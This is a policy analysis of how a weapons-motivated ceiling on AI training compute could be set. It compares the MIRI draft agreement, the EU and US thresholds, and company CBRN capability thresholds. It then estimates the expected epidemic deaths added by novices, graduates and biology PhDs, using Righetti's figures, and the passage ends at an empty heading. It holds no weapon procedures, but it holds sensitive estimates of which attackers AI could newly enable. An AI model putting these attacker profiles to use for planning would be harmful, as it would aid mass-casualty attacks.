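# Novices, experts or state programmes: whose weapons uplift should set a ceiling on AI training compute

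## What a weapons-motivated compute ceiling is, and what has to be decided

An AI model gets its abilities from training, a long computation in which chips adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large body of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. A compute ceiling is an agreed limit on how much compute any training run may use. Governments might want an international ceiling because they fear losing control of very capable systems, or because AI models could help people make biological or chemical weapons. A ceiling is weapons-motivated when the worry about weapons decides its level.

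The ceiling's level then depends on whose weapons work the governments want to prevent. A person who has never worked in a laboratory needs different help from a government institute full of microbiologists, and a model that is useful to one may be of little use to the other. A rule aimed at untrained people may plausibly lead to a much lower ceiling than a rule aimed at experts, as is commonly assumed, because a fairly weak model can already tell a beginner things that an expert knows by heart. But it may not, because a beginner needs help with every step of a long job, while an expert may need help with only one.

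### Compute as the thing to limit

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that chips use for fractions. FLOP measure the total work done, whereas FLOP per second measure the speed of the chips. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would be the car's speed. The totals are so large that writers give them as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by 24 zeros.

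Total compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) works through the case of 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. At half that rate, the 16 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in two years. A developer with a thousand such chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in under two weeks.

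The main attraction of limiting compute is that a developer can calculate how much a model will use before training starts. Heim and Koessler (2024) add in *Training Compute Thresholds* that outsiders can verify the figure. But nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists, and by then its developer may have published it or a thief may have copied it. Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

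Limits on AI development could also use measures other than compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He gave no initial level, as Rosario (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Davidmanheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic closer to any fixed limit. Compute also has counting problems, but they are milder. Some estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, while the EU also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. An agreement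 can settle this by defining what counts.

The harder problem is that training compute tracks capability only roughly. As compute increases, a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly, but what the model can do for a user improves much less evenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions scored close to zero on arithmetic problems, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Improvements made after pre-training weaken the link further. According to the same article, many of them improve performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would, while using far less compute.

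Methods also improve, so a ceiling fixed in FLOP becomes more permissive every year that governments leave it unchanged. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. For biological risk, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) warns that small models sometimes match or beat larger ones and that finding the level at which a model becomes more dangerous is not trivial. Compute correlates with capability well enough to make a ceiling worth considering, but the correlation does not establish how much compute a model needs before it can help with weapons.

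### Lines that trigger duties and lines that forbid training

The EU and the United States have both given compute thresholds legal force, but neither used them to ban training. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

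The clearest published example of a prohibition is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that works on the risks of superhuman AI. The draft has one line of each kind.

| Level | Instrument | What happens above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Developer reports to the government | Revoked 2025 |
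| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act (2024) | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties for the provider | In force |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft (2025) | Nobody may train | Proposal |
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft (2025) | Developer needs approval and accepts monitoring | Proposal |

The consequences of a mistake depend on whether a compute threshold triggers duties or prohibits training. If a threshold that triggers duties catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on evaluations, which will probably show that the model is harmless. Under a prohibition, the same model is never built, so the world goes without it and nobody can test it to discover the mistake. A dangerous model that falls below the prohibition threshold is still legal to build. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* accordingly treats compute as a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny. *Risk thresholds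 for frontier AI* (2024) goes further and argues that compute is too imperfect a proxy for risk to decide high-stakes questions directly.

A ceiling on training compute uses compute as a stand-in for danger. The best argument for this is that nothing better is available before training, and that arms control has long relied on similar stand-ins. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons in order to hinder the development of larger warheads, according to Scher and colleagues. The argument works only if the number chosen has a defensible link to the danger. The legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 can't supply that link, because they pick out models for attention by their size relative to the leading models of the time, and nobody calibrated them to the point at which training should stop. The European threshold covered GPT-4, and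 the American one was above every model then known.

### What the MIRI draft would do, and why its line is at 10^24

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft, first published in November 2025, as an example of an agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit the training code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that predate the agreement. The coalition's technical body could grant exceptions for purposes such as medical technology, and its director could immediately change the thresholds for thirty days if waiting would endanger security.

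No state has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues write that there is no political will for it. Events this past autumn support their view. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown of AI development, and the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

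MIRI's main aim is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task, and preventing misuse is secondary. Scher and colleagues list novel biological weapons among the dangers of advanced AI and note that a halt would reduce misuse too, so people who do not share their main fear might still support it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the numbers. It starts from the premise that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research unaided. Because passing that unknown point could be catastrophic, MIRI argues for stopping well short of the present frontier. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is a little below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), both near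 the frontier in 2025. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

MIRI mentions weapons once in this reasoning. As evidence that current models may be close to dangerous capabilities, it notes that AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out substantial help to novices with biological and chemical weapons. It also cites signs that AI is speeding up AI research inside the companies. MIRI expects one or two years to pass before an agreement takes effect. If efficiency triples each year, a 10^24 run would by then be equivalent to a run three to nine times as large today, which is about the level of the two models just named. Larger runs are easier to detect, which is a reason to set a higher line, but MIRI gives this little weight. The monitoring line at 10^22 is high enough that hobbyists will not cross it by accident.

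A negotiator concerned with weapons cannot simply adopt MIRI's figure of 10^24. MIRI regards today's frontier models as not yet dangerous for its purposes, but it also cites the companies' doubts about those same models in novices' hands. If the aim is to prevent help to novices, frontier models may already have passed the point of concern, and 10^24 could be too high or about right. If the aim is to prevent help to state scientists with weapons that do not yet exist, 10^24 might be far lower than necessary. MIRI's argument does not settle either case, because MIRI measures its margin from existing models rather than from a test of what novices or experts achieve.

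### No published ceiling rests on a weapons criterion

As far as the literature up to November 2026 shows, nobody has published a compute ceiling derived from a weapons criterion. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals and found compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Some proposals are tiered. For example, one plan by Tolga Bilge would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and forbid it above 2.5 × 10^25. Weapons appear in this literature as one danger among several, alongside cyberattacks and loss of human control. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* gives an example cap of 10^27 FLOP and a limit on how fast a model may run. The aim, as the chapter *How to not build AGI* explains, is to prevent AI that generally matches or exceeds humans. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI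 via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's compute used to make models more capable, to delay a runaway acceleration of AI research.

Two texts come close to a weapons criterion. Executive Order 14110 named, among the dangers of the models it covered, "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is close to a rule about novices, but the order's 10^26 threshold was not based on any measurement of non-experts. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion by the researcher Luca Righetti to work backwards from a result that would convince policymakers to intervene, for instance by pausing development. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could succeed in making a biological weapon. He rightly starts with the evidence, but his suggestion contains no compute figure.

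### Uplift, and the people who might receive it

Such a trial would measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with the internet and other existing resources. Much dangerous information is already public, so a model that only repeats it adds little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that some companies compare against the resources of a fixed year, such as 2023, and others against whatever is available now. If the baseline moves, each new model is compared with better search tools and earlier AI models, so it can look harmless even as the total help available to an attacker grows.

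Uplift also depends on who receives it. Four classes of attacker cover the range:

- A novice has no laboratory training in the relevant field and at most a general science degree.
- A skilled lone actor is one person, or a group of up to five, with doctoral-level training in a relevant field and no organisation behind them.
- An organised group is a non-state body with money, facilities and several trained members.
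- A state programme is a weapons effort that a government runs or backs, with expert teams and dedicated facilities.

The weapon varies too. A known agent is a pathogen, toxin or chemical that the literature already describes, whereas a novel agent does not yet exist and would take original research. A 2024 OpenAI uplift study drew much the same distinction between wider access to known biological threats and help with new ones, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) documents that companies' safety policies tend to pair the less skilled attacker with the known weapon and expert-level help with the novel one. This pairing is a convention, and a rule based on it could miss a trained chemist who wants help with a known agent.

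### The order of work

Whoever sets the ceiling must first write a criterion, because "no help with weapons" is too vague to test. There are two main candidates. A novice criterion would ban training any model that substantially helps novices make a known agent. An expert criterion would ban training any model that substantially helps trained people or state teams, and it would have to specify whether it covers known agents, novel agents or both.

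Deciding whether novices, experts or state programmes should set the ceiling requires estimating the expected harm from each, which depends on how many would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed with and without a model, and how many people a successful attack would kill. A small class of attackers can account for most of the expected harm if its attacks are large enough. Researchers then have to test models against the chosen criterion, with participants whose training matches the attackers'.

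Test results apply to particular models, so they must be converted into amounts of training compute before they can be used to set a ceiling. For each pairing of attacker and weapon, there is a smallest amount of training compute at which a model built with a given year's methods begins to help substantially. A ceiling that covers several pairings must be below the smallest of these amounts. Setting it lower than necessary would sacrifice benefits of AI and also make the ceiling harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden chips becomes intractable as the threshold falls, because smaller facilities are enough to break the rule.

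The final check is whether the ceiling would stop the people it is meant to stop. A novice may be able to download a model that predates the agreement, and a government may be able to secretly train a model above the ceiling.

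## Writing the criterion: which attacker, which weapon, how much help

A criterion for a compute ceiling has to be precise enough that two governments that disagree about a model could run the same test and accept the result. It must therefore specify who receives the help, which weapon they are trying to make, and how much more they must achieve with the model than without it before the help counts as substantial.

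The closest existing texts to such a criterion are the capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the company adds safeguards. The companies wrote them to guide that decision, so the wording is too loose for a prohibition.

### The companies' wordings, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. In 2026, Anthropic replaced its CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 levels (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) with CB-1 and CB-2 (for chemical and biological weapons). Google DeepMind calls such a level a "critical capability level".

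| Threshold | Attacker | Weapon | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threat | "Meaningful", compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical, first part | Expert | Highly dangerous novel threat | Enough to enable development |
| OpenAI Critical, second part | None specified, because the model does the work | Regulated or novel biological threat | The full production cycle without human intervention |
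| Anthropic CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Any CBRN weapon | "Significant" |
| Anthropic CBRN-4 | Moderately resourced state programme with expert teams | Any CBRN weapon, with novel design as one example | "Substantial" |
| Anthropic CB-1 | As CBRN-3 | Known chemical or biological weapon | "Significant" |
| Anthropic CB-2 | More capable attackers | Novel chemical or biological weapon | "Significant" |
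| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Any CBRN weapon | Uplift, with no figure |

OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were widely used. A fixed baseline suits a ceiling because the help from successive models adds up. But it is hard to use in a trial today, because researchers can't easily give the comparison group the internet of 2021.

The second part of Critical applies only to biological threats, so a model that could make a chemical weapon unaided would not meet it. OpenAI also prioritises biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. A ceiling meant to cover chemical weapons would need a separate chemical test.

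The two levels also have different consequences. OpenAI can keep training a model that reaches High, but it requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A government that used the definition of High to set a ceiling would therefore ban models that OpenAI builds and sells with safeguards. That may be justified, since safeguards can fail, but people who accept the definition might not agree to ban every model that meets it.

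OpenAI's wording may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework after its Astra model had neared the critical level for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Much of the document dates from 2023 (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). On 1 September OpenAI was still applying the existing framework, and its *Path to Astra* links to the 2025 update. *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI overview from 18 November, is arranged by the stages of a model's life, from research to public release. No revised weapons thresholds appear to have been published by then, so the April 2025 wording is the latest available.

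### Two changes at once

Between High and Critical, the attacker changes from a novice to an expert, and the weapon changes from a known agent to a novel one. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 differ in the same two ways. Changing both at once does no harm if a company only wants an early warning and a later one, but it makes the thresholds a poor guide to whose uplift should set a ceiling.

Researchers can learn what difference the attacker makes only if they keep the weapon the same. Suppose they found that a model needs a hundred times more training compute to reach Critical than to reach High. This would not show that a rule about experts allows a much higher ceiling than a rule about novices, because the extra compute might be needed entirely for the original research that a novel agent takes. An expert who wants a known agent might need less help from a model than a novice does.

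Separating the two choices gives four combinations.

| | Known agent | Novel agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | OpenAI High; Anthropic CBRN-3, now CB-1; Google DeepMind's level | No threshold of its own |
| **Trained person, organised group or state programme** | No general threshold; CBRN-4 covered part of it for state programmes, and Google DeepMind's level may cover some lone experts | OpenAI Critical, first part; Anthropic CBRN-4, now CB-2 |

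The second part of Critical applies to all four cells for biological weapons, but only once a model can do the whole job without human help. Such a model would serve a novice and an expert equally well, and the clause covers regulated agents as well as novel ones.

The empty cell for novices and novel agents is fairly harmless. If a model could guide untrained people through original weapons research, it could almost certainly help experts with the same research, and the thresholds for experts would already apply.

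The gap for trained people and known agents is more serious, because a model could fall into it without reaching either of the usual thresholds. If a model supplied the one step a trained chemist lacks but left a novice stuck at the next, it would stay below High. It would also stay below Critical, because the weapon is not new.

Anthropic's revision probably widened this gap. CBRN-4's examples of help to a state programme included "substantially accelerating existing processes", which could apply to a known agent. CB-2 depends on the weapon being novel, so a model that only speeds up a government team's work on a known agent would seem to fall outside it.

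### Whether the gap is deliberate

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it described both helping beginners and enhancing experts as routes to misuse, according to *Risky Business*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. OpenAI nevertheless defined High by novices alone. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how the company meets its legal obligations, has three tiers for these weapons. The upper two repeat High and Critical. The lowest covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information, but it also includes any model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". OpenAI therefore places help to experts in the lowest tier unless the weapon is novel.

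In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Amazon researchers and outside specialists argue for leaving experts out of uplift evaluations (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They say people with medium or high skill can already plan or carry out attacks without a model, so including them would mix existing ability with uplift. They add that most safety policies are about people whom a model newly enables.

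The first reason is weak as a general claim. A trial comparing experts who have a model with similar experts who don't would separate uplift from existing ability. The premise is also doubtful. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research non-profit GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates that only about 20% of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology could synthesise a virus today. In his scenario with a capable AI model, the share rises to 40%. These are one researcher's judgements, reviewed by experts and forecasters, and nobody has measured either share. But if they are even roughly right, a model could newly enable most trained biologists too.

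A better argument for the gap is that known dangerous agents are also the subject of legitimate research, so a model that helps a virologist work faster will probably help with some of the steps towards a weapon. A threshold triggered by any help to experts would catch nearly every useful scientific model. That is a good reason to require a large amount of help before the criterion applies, but it does not justify having no criterion, particularly since Bruce Ivins, the man suspected of the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, was a trained scientist thought to have acted alone with a known agent.

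### Putting limits on each class of attacker

Words such as "novice" and "expert" can be interpreted differently, so a criterion should also state the attacker's training, team size and facilities. Righetti distinguishes five classes, which fit the four used here reasonably well.

| GovAI class | People and facilities | Budget | Class used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1–5 people, none with more than an undergraduate degree; basic home set-up | $10,000–$1 million | Novice |
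| Highly skilled individuals | 1–5 people with relevant doctorates; possibly a university facility | $10,000–$1 million | Skilled lone actor |
| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of people with relevant doctorates; moderately sophisticated facility | $1 million–$100 million | Organised group |
| Moderately capable group | More than tens of people with relevant doctorates; purpose-built facilities; plausibly state-affiliated | $10 million–$1 billion | Usually a state programme |
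| Highly capable group | World-class team; state-of-the-art facilities; probably state-affiliated | Over $100 million, up to $10 billion | State programme |

Money alone does not separate these classes. The two kinds of individual have the same budget range, so Google DeepMind's description of attackers by their resources could cover a lone scientist with a doctorate as well as a beginner. This may make its threshold broader than the others, and it leaves the required skill unclear. By the estimate Righetti cites, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. South Africa's biological weapons programme cost about $30 million and Iraq's about $80 million. A state programme can therefore spend less than a terrorist group, so a criterion for states has to refer to government backing, expert teams and facilities.

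Novices are just as hard to define. Gupta and colleagues set both a minimum and a maximum level of education. For the biological part of their study, participants had to have completed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology or cell biology, but not a full biology degree. The researchers excluded people with no scientific education, believing that they could not act on a model's instructions. Righetti's non-experts, by contrast, include graduates, and OpenAI's novice can be anyone with a basic relevant background.

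Someone with a biology degree and a year in a university laboratory is therefore a non-expert under Righetti's scheme but too skilled for the Amazon study. In the four classes used here, this person falls between the novice and the skilled lone actor. A negotiator should state which class such people belong to, because otherwise a government could raise or lower the measured uplift by recruiting different participants.

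Legal texts offer limited help with these boundaries. Executive Order 14110 referred to non-experts but did not settle how much education such a person may have or whether the weapon must be new. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework's general definition of risk is based on the scale of harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its description of weapons risk mentions "malicious actors" without stating their skill, which is addressed only in OpenAI's own tiers.

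### Turning "substantial" into a number

Even when a criterion specifies the attacker and the weapon, a word such as "meaningful" can cover almost any amount of help. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, objects that the High threshold leaves it unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

Anthropic used a ratio to assess Claude Opus 4, which it released in 2025. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a planning trial, with no laboratory work, in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts then graded the plans. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a five-fold increase in the score,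 and Claude Opus 4 reached about 2.5-fold.

One weakness of a ratio is that it depends heavily on how well people do without the model. The internet-only group scored about 25%, so a fivefold increase would require a score of 125% on a scale that ends at 100%. If the comparison group had scored 10%, a score of 50% would have met the threshold. A plan with five times the score also doesn't imply five times as many successful attacks, since a plan can gain many marks and still contain one fatal error. The choice of five, rather than three or eight, has no clear derivation.

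Righetti's threshold has two parts, the first of which counts people who succeed. A randomised trial would have to find that a model adds ten percentage points to the share of science, technology, engineering or mathematics graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. The model would also have to help produce attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. One can multiply the increase in the share by the size of a population to estimate how many more people could succeed, which is not possible with a plan score. But ten is a round number, and the trial's result would change with a different virus, a longer trial or more persistent participants.

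Whether help is measured as a ratio or a difference can decide who counts as having received substantial help, as Righetti's estimates for his AI scenario show.

| People | Could succeed now | With the AI model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 points |
| Science and technology graduates | 1% | 11% | 11 | 10 points |
| Other people | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 points |

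A five-fold line applied to these shares would count the graduates and the other people as substantially helped, but not the trained biologists. A ten-point line would count the biologists and the graduates, but not the other people. So before collecting any evidence, someone who picks a ratio has tilted the criterion towards novices, and someone who picks a difference has tilted it towards people who already have some chance of success.

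Gupta and colleagues use a stricter rule. The model must improve an expert-rated measure of a plan by at least 10% of the measure's range, and the improvement must be statistically significant after correcting for testing many measures. Both conditions must hold when participants write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to improve an existing plan. This protects against false alarms, but a model that is very useful for only one of the two tasks would not count. In their study, scores sometimes rose on one task and fell on the other.

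They add a reliability test, with limits based on past plots. In 23 of 89 recorded biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, or about 26%, the plotters used one. A model fails this part of the test if experts put the average chance of delivering the weapon above that figure (a separate limit applies to mass casualties). The link to real events is welcome, but the test considers only plans written with the model, so it can't show how much the model raised the chance of success.

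The number also determines how large a trial must be. Under the usual formula, researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 11% at the 5% significance level need around a hundred people in each group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, which is also ten points, takes roughly three hundred per group. Anthropic's trial had 8 to 10 people in each condition, according to Gupta and colleagues' comparison of earlier studies. A small trial can easily miss a real effect, so a criterion has to specify what happens when the result is unclear.

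OpenAI and Anthropic have both answered that question cautiously, applying stronger safeguards to models for which they could not rule out the relevant help. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under a ceiling, the same caution would prohibit a model that has not been shown to give such help. A government might accept that for a weapon that could kill millions, but the criterion should state the burden of proof, because it could change the ceiling as much as the choice of attacker does.

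### Wordings that researchers could test

A novice criterion that specifies all three parts might prohibit training any model that raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates without laboratory training who can complete a set of harmless tasks. The tasks would be as demanding as making a specified known agent. The comparison group would have the internet and the tools available in a fixed year. The ten-point threshold is negotiable, but everyone would know what a trial had to measure.

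An expert criterion for known agents could use the same tasks and baseline, with participants who have relevant doctorates. Changing only the attacker would show whether the novice or the expert needs the more capable model. If most experts succeed without a model, the share who succeed can't rise much, so the criterion should measure the time or the number of attempts they save.

A criterion for state programmes and novel agents needs a different measure, because a government needs only one successful team and the share of people who succeed matters little. Researchers could give expert teams a harmless research problem of comparable difficulty and measure how much sooner they solve it with the model. The company thresholds for novel weapons give no figure for this speed-up, so a negotiator would have to choose one. The negotiator would also have to define "novel", since a modified version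 of a known pathogen might or might not count.

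## Estimating expected harm from individuals, trained and untrained

A testable criterion does not tell a negotiator which attackers matter most. One way to compare them is to estimate how many deaths a year a model would add through each class:

number of people × share who try in a year × rise in the chance of success × deaths if they succeed

The harm the model adds is the sum of these products over all classes.

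The third term is the rise in the chance of success, not the chance itself. A class whose members succeed half the time with or without a model adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous they are. Governments may have good reason to worry about such people, but a ceiling on training compute would not stop them. The formula also treats the share who try as fixed. If a model makes people more willing to try, the estimate has to multiply the share who try by their chance of success with the model, then subtract the same product without it.

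The estimates below cover individuals and very small groups. Organised groups and state programmes need separate numbers.

### Counting heads

The simplest argument for concentrating on novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people given the chance. There would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans but only 0.2 among 200,000 American biology PhDs, a ratio of 1,500 to one.

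The two classes would matter equally if an expert's attempt had 1,500 times the expected damage of a novice's, for example by being 150 times as likely to succeed and ten times as deadly when it succeeds. That is conceivable for today's risk, because a novice's chance of success may be close to zero.

It is much harder for a larger rise in experts' chance of success to offset their smaller numbers, because nobody's chance can rise by more than 100 percentage points. If there are 1,500 novices for every expert and a model raises the novices' chance by just a tenth of a point, the experts' chance would have to rise by 150 points to add as much harm, which is impossible. Experts could then account for more of the added harm only if they were more likely to try or their attacks were deadlier.

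The count uses the same one-in-a-million figure for everyone, which rules out the first of these by assumption. This is its weakest point, because people who study pathogens for a living may be more likely than others to think of using one, and they have less reason to expect failure.

### Righetti's estimates for each class

Righetti considers attacks in which one to five people make a known virus and deliberately cause an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths. He gives separate figures for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, who are skilled lone actors in the terms used here, for science and technology graduates, and for everyone else, who are mostly novices. The second figure in each pair below is for a world with an AI model that meets his two-part threshold for laboratory help and attack planning.

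| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, would overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

To estimate the populations, Righetti started from American degree statistics, discounted them for outdated skills and lack of money, and scaled the result up to the world. He arrived at nearly 1,470 people without a biology PhD for each person with one, very close to the ratio in the simple count.

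Laboratory success is much less certain. In an earlier assessment, 12 experts gave highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance of success and novices a 0–5% chance. The median answers to a larger survey implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for graduates. Righetti settled on 20% and 1%.

These figures allow for people giving up. Righetti estimates that of those who put in a month of effort, about 16% would continue for six months and 8% for a year. Yet according to the survey answers, about 85% of the graduates' successes would come from people who persist for at least six months. A model that helped beginners only after a year of practice would therefore come too late for most who try. To raise the overall success rate much, it would have to help them succeed within three to six months.

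Intent is the hardest factor to estimate. A database of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons contains 13 cases from 1993 to 2024 in which people pursued biological agents other than toxins. If about half of those people had degrees, the rate is 0.01 attempts a year per million graduates. Righetti also considered publicly known plots to assassinate American presidents, which occur at roughly ten times that rate. He uses a figure between the two for graduates, 0.03 per million, and one ten times higher for PhDs because they know more about pathogens and have better odds of success.

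The last two parameters are the same for every class. Righetti gives a released virus a 20% chance of causing an epidemic and assumes an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average.

The graduates' rise from 1% to 11% is the only change in the table that follows from the definition of the scenario. Righetti uses his judgement to double the PhDs' success, raise everyone else's tenfold and double novices' intent. He leaves the practical obstacles unchanged, reasoning that the model's help with planning would roughly cancel out the lower ability of the people it newly enables.

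### A mislabelled parameter

Righetti's summary table describes the parameter for practical obstacles as the share who "would still be caught or stopped" and puts it at 67% for PhDs and 33% for the other classes. Read literally, this would make trained biologists twice as likely as beginners to fail at this stage.

The label is wrong. In the section on this parameter, Righetti defines it as the share who overcome real-world obstacles, and he gives PhDs the higher figure because their work would look more legitimate. The values there are 65% and 26%. (He also mentions an adjustment to 50% for novices, but his tables do not use it.)

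Righetti's totals confirm this. He reports that 89,000 people could make such a virus and get past the obstacles today, and that 981,000 could with the AI model. If the parameter is the share who get through, multiplying the point estimates in the table above gives about 124,000 and 1.1 million. If it were the share who are stopped, the summary table's values would give about 280,000 and 2.8 million.

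### The headline rise

Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%. His 90% intervals overlap a good deal, at 0.02–1.4% without the model and 0.15–13% with it. Expected annual deaths would rise from 2,000 (146–35,000) to 14,000 (1,200–305,000). He values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year.

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the estimates and supplied their own. Their medians were somewhat lower, with an annual chance of 0.1% without the model and 0.6% with it, and deaths of 2,000 and 8,000 respectively. The similarity to Righetti's estimates is weaker evidence for them because the reviewers had read his draft, including his numbers, before they answered. The reviewers also disagreed so much that some of their ranges did not overlap.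 The abstract on GovAI's website gives 0.1% and 0.6% as Righetti's own conclusion, with no explanation of the difference from the full report.

The death figures are probably too low for estimating expected harm. They are medians from Righetti's simulations, but expected harm is a mean, and a few enormous epidemics pull the mean far above the median. Multiplying his point estimates gives about 4,000 deaths a year without the model and 28,000 with it, twice his headline figures. The difference matters to a government weighing a ceiling against the benefits it would lose, though it does not much affect the comparison between classes.

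### Whose attacks account for the rise

Righetti does not report how much of the risk comes from each class. The following figures are calculated from his point estimates, using 65% and 26% for practical obstacles, so they leave out his uncertainty.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, without the model | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.16% |
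| Annual chance of an epidemic, with the model | 0.23% | 0.69% | 0.21% | 1.13% |
| Share of the risk, without the model | 74% | 20% | 7% | |
| Share of the risk, with the model | 21% | 61% | 18% | |
| Share of the rise | 12% | 68% | 20% | |

The totals are close to Righetti's 0.15% and 1.0%, which also suggests that this reading of the mislabelled parameter is right. Using the summary table's 67% and 33% instead lowers the PhDs' share from 70% to 18%.

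PhDs account for most of today's risk. There are about 133 graduates for every PhD, but a PhD is ten times as likely to try and 50 times as likely to succeed. With the model, a PhD is only five times as likely to try and nine times as likely to succeed, so graduates pose more risk as a group because there are so many more of them.

The last row matters most for setting a ceiling. Trained biologists account for about three quarters of the existing risk but only an eighth of the risk the model adds. If Righetti's point estimates are right, a government that wants to prevent the added harm from lone actors with known viruses should mainly worry about novices.

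### How easily the ranking changes

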